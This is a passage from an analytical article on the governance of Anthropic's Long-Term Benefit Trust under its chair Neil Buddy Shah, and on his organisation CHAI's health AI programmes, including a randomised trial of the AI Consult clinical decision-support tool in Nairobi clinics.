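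Shah is the only remaining trustee from that first selection. Critics therefore have a reason to want more evidence of his independence, but this does not show that he lacks it. Cuéllar's move from the Trust to a senior job at Anthropic is a more concrete concern, and a business relationship between CHAI and an AI company would raise a similar one.

### Founder control after the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, and the right to vote has little to do with how much of the company someone owns.

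| Class | Holder | Vote | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

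Founder LLC's power comes from a single Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock cannot dilute this share, which also decides who fills the board seats that the Trust does not. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

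Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Judging by the size of another holding that Lichtenberg describes, that is roughly 1.4% of the company each, or 10% for all seven together. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing any of their 50.1%. The pledge makes them less likely to pursue profit for its own sake, but it also means they could keep control with very little of their own money at risk.

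The founders still cannot choose most of the directors, so in that respect the listing left the Trust's main power intact. That power has no expiry date, so the Trust should become more important as founders leave. But Sharma mentions that, under the proposed charter, one of the Trust's seats carries additional approval requirements, which most descriptions of the Trust omit. The Trust has four of the seven seats, so if somebody else can refuse its candidate for one of them, it can be sure of filling only three.

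The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, a status meant for companies where one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. Such companies are exempt from some normal requirements, including having a nominations and governance committee made up of independent directors. In KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber of Reuters report that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

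The board's safety and risk committee looks better for the Trust. Neither of its two members works for Anthropic. The trustees appointed one, Narasimhan, and very probably appointed the other, Liddell.

### Who can stop a model release

The trustees could not simply order Anthropic to hold back a model from release, even if they were convinced it was dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Popular AI is an anonymous newsletter, but its account fits what Anthropic has said about the Trust since 2023.

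Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the risk report, unless the argument about competitors applies, in which case the board and the Trust become involved. Otherwise, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace the directors they had elected and hope that the new ones acted in time.

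Frazier had not seen an explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. The lack of one may matter less than it seems, because Delaware law gives the board ultimate authority over the company, and the board can normally overrule the chief executive. But a majority would have to agree, and with a seat empty, the Trust's directors are not a majority of those in office. A week is also very little time for part-time directors to understand a technical dispute and side against the managers who know the model best.

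OpenAI has a clearer rule. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of its controlling non-profit can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In ordinary cases OpenAI's chief executive still decides on releases. Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's founding members, joined the non-profit's board in September 2026. Many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company they oversee but have less direct power to stop it.

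Any pause would also cost money. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch, so that they know what it would cost. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand against roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. It could probably afford to hold back one model for three months, since its existing models would still bring in revenue. A pause of a year or more would be far harder to sustain, and the trustees would be asking for something against the interests of nearly everyone with money in the company.

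Shah does not appear to have answered any of these criticisms in his own name. The Trust contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, which would give the trustees a regular opportunity to disagree with the company in public.

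## AI in Shah's work at the Clinton Health Access Initiative

Shah's full-time job also involves AI. CHAI helps governments in poor countries find, buy and use new medical tools, and some of those tools now run on models like Anthropic's. AI companies might therefore want CHAI as a customer or partner.

### How CHAI lowers prices

CHAI began in 2002 with HIV drugs. As Shah told Samarthya-Howard, the drugs kept patients alive but cost $10,000 per patient per year, and manufacturers were not trying to charge less in the places where more than 95% of people with the disease lived. CHAI helped pool money from national governments, foundations and international bodies. It could then offer manufacturers hundreds of millions of dollars in guaranteed sales if they greatly increased production and cut the price.

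The guarantee works because it removes a risk for the manufacturer. A company that knows it will sell a large volume can pay for another production line, which lowers the cost of each dose. This requires a buyer that can promise the purchases. Shah pointed out that large international funds do this for HIV, malaria and vaccines, but reading glasses have no such buyer.

Import duties and middlemen can make a cheap product expensive by the time it reaches the patient. CHAI asks governments to put products on their lists of essential medicines, which often exempts them from import duties. If government health workers then deliver the product, no trader adds a markup.

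CHAI almost never delivers anything itself. It works through governments and private companies because, in Shah's view, they have the scale, will still be there later and know local conditions best. For HIV, it helped governments buy the drugs, build supply chains and overcome the stigma that kept patients away. Shah joined CHAI two decades after this work began, and he also credits partners, so his account does not establish how much of the fall in drug prices CHAI caused.

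### An "AI doctor for all"

CHAI makes the case for its AI programme on a web page, *AI for Health*. It argues that health systems in low- and middle-income countries have had to work around a shortage of experts. Clinicians and imaging specialists are expensive and take years to train, so many patients travel for hours to reach a clinic that may not be able to diagnose them. AI could make some of that expertise cheap. CHAI also argues that earlier health innovations took decades to reach people in Africa and parts of Asia, and that AI will follow the same pattern unless someone intervenes.

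The programme has three parts. The first, which CHAI calls an "AI doctor for all", is mainly clinical decision support, software that helps a health worker diagnose and treat a patient. The second uses AI with X-rays, ultrasound and smartphone sensors for diagnostics. The third helps governments set up national health intelligence centres, which combine a country's health data so that officials can plan services and watch for disease.

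CHAI's clearest results so far are in diagnostics. According to CHAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), its affiliate, the William J. Clinton Foundation, screened more than 721,000 people for tuberculosis in 11 Indian states in 2024, using portable chest X-rays that AI helps interpret. It found nearly 6,000 cases, about one in every 120 people screened. A third of those patients had no symptoms, and CHAI believes ordinary screening would have missed them.

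These numbers are useful, but they combine the effects of visiting people where they live, having an X-ray machine and having AI read the image. CHAI gives no comparison with similar places that lacked the programme, which Shah wanted for reading glasses in South Africa. The argument for AI is strongest where nobody else could read the scan. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) quotes Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, making this point about tuberculosis screening in refugee camps in Chad, where "there were no radiologists" for the software to replace.

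Rwanda has the best-documented intelligence centre. Its government launched the centre in April 2025 to analyse data from community health workers, clinics and hospitals as the data come in, according to the Rwanda Ministry of Health's *National Health Intelligence Center (NHIC)*. That November the Gates Foundation committed $4,303,227 to CHAI over three years to help the ministry build up the centre and get its health AI lab working. The grant notice, the Gates Foundation's *Clinton Health Access Initiative Inc* (2025), mentions uses in primary care as well as data analysis. No results from the centre appear to be public yet.

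In July 2026 CHAI, the Agency Fund and Endless Network launched a broader project, which CHAI described in *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026). Most medical AI relies on data from rich countries, so it fits their languages, diseases and equipment. A developer in Ghana or Mozambique has little local data and no suitable way to test whether a tool works. The project's four working groups are creating a marketplace for health data, a free design for decision-support software, methods for testing AI tools in a particular setting, and guidance for governments that want to buy them.

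The testing group may be the most useful of the four. CHAI admits that earlier internet and mobile health tools led to many experiments but little lasting benefit. A ministry that can't test a product before buying it will probably get the same result.

### Shah's own statements

Shah has written little about AI in health under his own name. In his signed letter for CHAI's annual report, published in October 2025, he wrote that the X-rays in India offer expert-level diagnosis in places without radiologists. The letter also gives the price of the portable devices as $11, which is implausibly low for an X-ray machine and may instead be the cost of a scan.

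The World of DaaS podcast episode *Neil Buddy Shah, Clinton Health CEO* (2024) covered the use of machine learning to direct aid where data are scarce, which is close to Shah's earlier work at IDinsight. In a later podcast, he spoke with Anubha Rawat about global health after the aid cuts of 2025. According to the summary of that episode, *Intentional Collaboration in a Changing Global Health Landscape*, Shah urged health leaders to think about AI as a powerful technology that low-income countries could use to build models of care at scale, but "not as a fix-all".

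Those words are the podcast's rather than Shah's, but they suggest he is more cautious than a phrase like "AI doctor for all" implies. The summary also gives his title at Anthropic's Trust when introducing his argument, so listeners heard the case for AI from someone with a formal role at an AI company.

### Five million deaths

CHAI says that "quality gaps of many kinds" contribute to an estimated five million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. Those gaps include poor diagnosis and staff shortages, but the estimate would presumably also count a patient whose clinic correctly diagnoses pneumonia but has no oxygen. Better software would not help that patient.

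CHAI claims only that AI can help close the part of the gap that comes from inaccurate diagnosis and weak support for clinical decisions. It does not estimate how many deaths that part accounts for, so the five million figure is not an estimate of the lives AI could save.

Quality still matters, because getting people to a clinic is not enough if the clinic then makes the wrong decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites research on deaths in these countries from conditions that health care can treat. In 60% of those deaths, the patient had already reached the health system.

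### The trial in Nairobi

Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, hosted two of the largest studies of whether AI improves those decisions enough to help patients. Both tested AI Consult, the kind of decision support that CHAI wants to spread, though CHAI did not run either study.

The first study, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. All the surveyed users said it improved the care they gave. However, fewer errors on review do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Bilal Mateen, who helped to lead the later trial, told Global Washington in *AI with Accountability* that AI tools have repeatedly been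 more accurate than doctors, but that this alone does not show that patients will be better off.

Agweyu and colleagues therefore ran a trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. With AI Consult, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checked the notes as an officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

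The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of experienced Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). These raw rates are a little misleading because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers without the tool saw 585 patients and officers with it saw 90. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so they could not rule out that the tool made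 no difference.

The result is disappointing. It suggests that a large benefit is unlikely at clinics like these, though a small one is still quite possible. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that gives advice. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to measure a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths, and they decided not to extend the trial.

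Two weeks is also a short follow-up period. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer the child. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the tool, she said, the child "would have just gone home". An infant like that might seem well for months, so a phone call after 14 days would probably not reveal the mistake. One case doesn't show how often this happens.

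The other measures were mixed. Doctors on the panel reviewed 2,000 visits and were clearly more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI Consult. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition. Better decisions should have shown up in these measures, although some of them covered few patients.

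The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The doctors thought the officer's response was unjustified 72% of the time.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would presumably give better advice, but this would help less if officers kept disregarding good advice. Training, and alerts that give a busy clinician a convincing reason to stop, may matter more than a better model.

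Cost is less of an obstacle. The model cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. If the tool really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees come to roughly $8 for each failure prevented, before the cost of computers, software and training. CHAI has little room to negotiate fees that low. The other half of its method, working with governments until health workers use a product, is much more relevant to the problem that the trial uncovered.

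It is uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere. Penda's clinics are urban and private, and they already audit their clinicians' work, so the AI had fewer mistakes to catch. A rural public clinic might benefit more, but Sands warned that many primary care clinics still lack electricity or an internet connection. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

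The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. Since the main result was negative, these interests give little reason to doubt it.

### CHAI and the AI companies

CHAI does not appear to have announced any funding, tools or partnership from Anthropic or its competitors. Some leading AI companies attended the meeting in Italy that led to the AI Commons, but CHAI did not name them or mention any money from them.

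CHAI and the AI companies work in the same places. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government, promising to support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and deaths in childbirth, and to give government developers access to Claude. A month earlier, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation had committed up to $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, as Jerving reported. The announcements don't mention CHAI.

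CHAI has advertised for a *Senior Technical Advisor, Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to work inside the same ministry's intelligence centre. The adviser would report to both the centre's leaders and a CHAI manager. The duties include coordinating private-sector partners, supporting the purchase of computing services, and making sure no AI system reaches patients without ethical and clinical clearance. Someone on CHAI's staff could therefore help Rwanda judge a product from Anthropic or OpenAI while CHAI's chief executive chairs Anthropic's Trust.

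The Gates Foundation, which already funds CHAI's work at the centre, could connect CHAI more closely to Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic and the foundation committed $200 million in grants, Claude credits and technical support over four years, with health in poorer countries as the largest part. They plan to work with health ministries and "their implementing partners" on using health data to deploy staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. CHAI does this kind of work in Rwanda, so it could plausibly receive Claude credits through the programme.

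Shah owns no Anthropic stock and would not profit if Rwanda chose Claude. The greater risk is that CHAI could come to depend on Anthropic's support, which would give him a reason to avoid opposing the company's managers. CHAI could reduce that risk by disclosing any help it receives from AI companies and by keeping Shah out of decisions about whose models it recommends.
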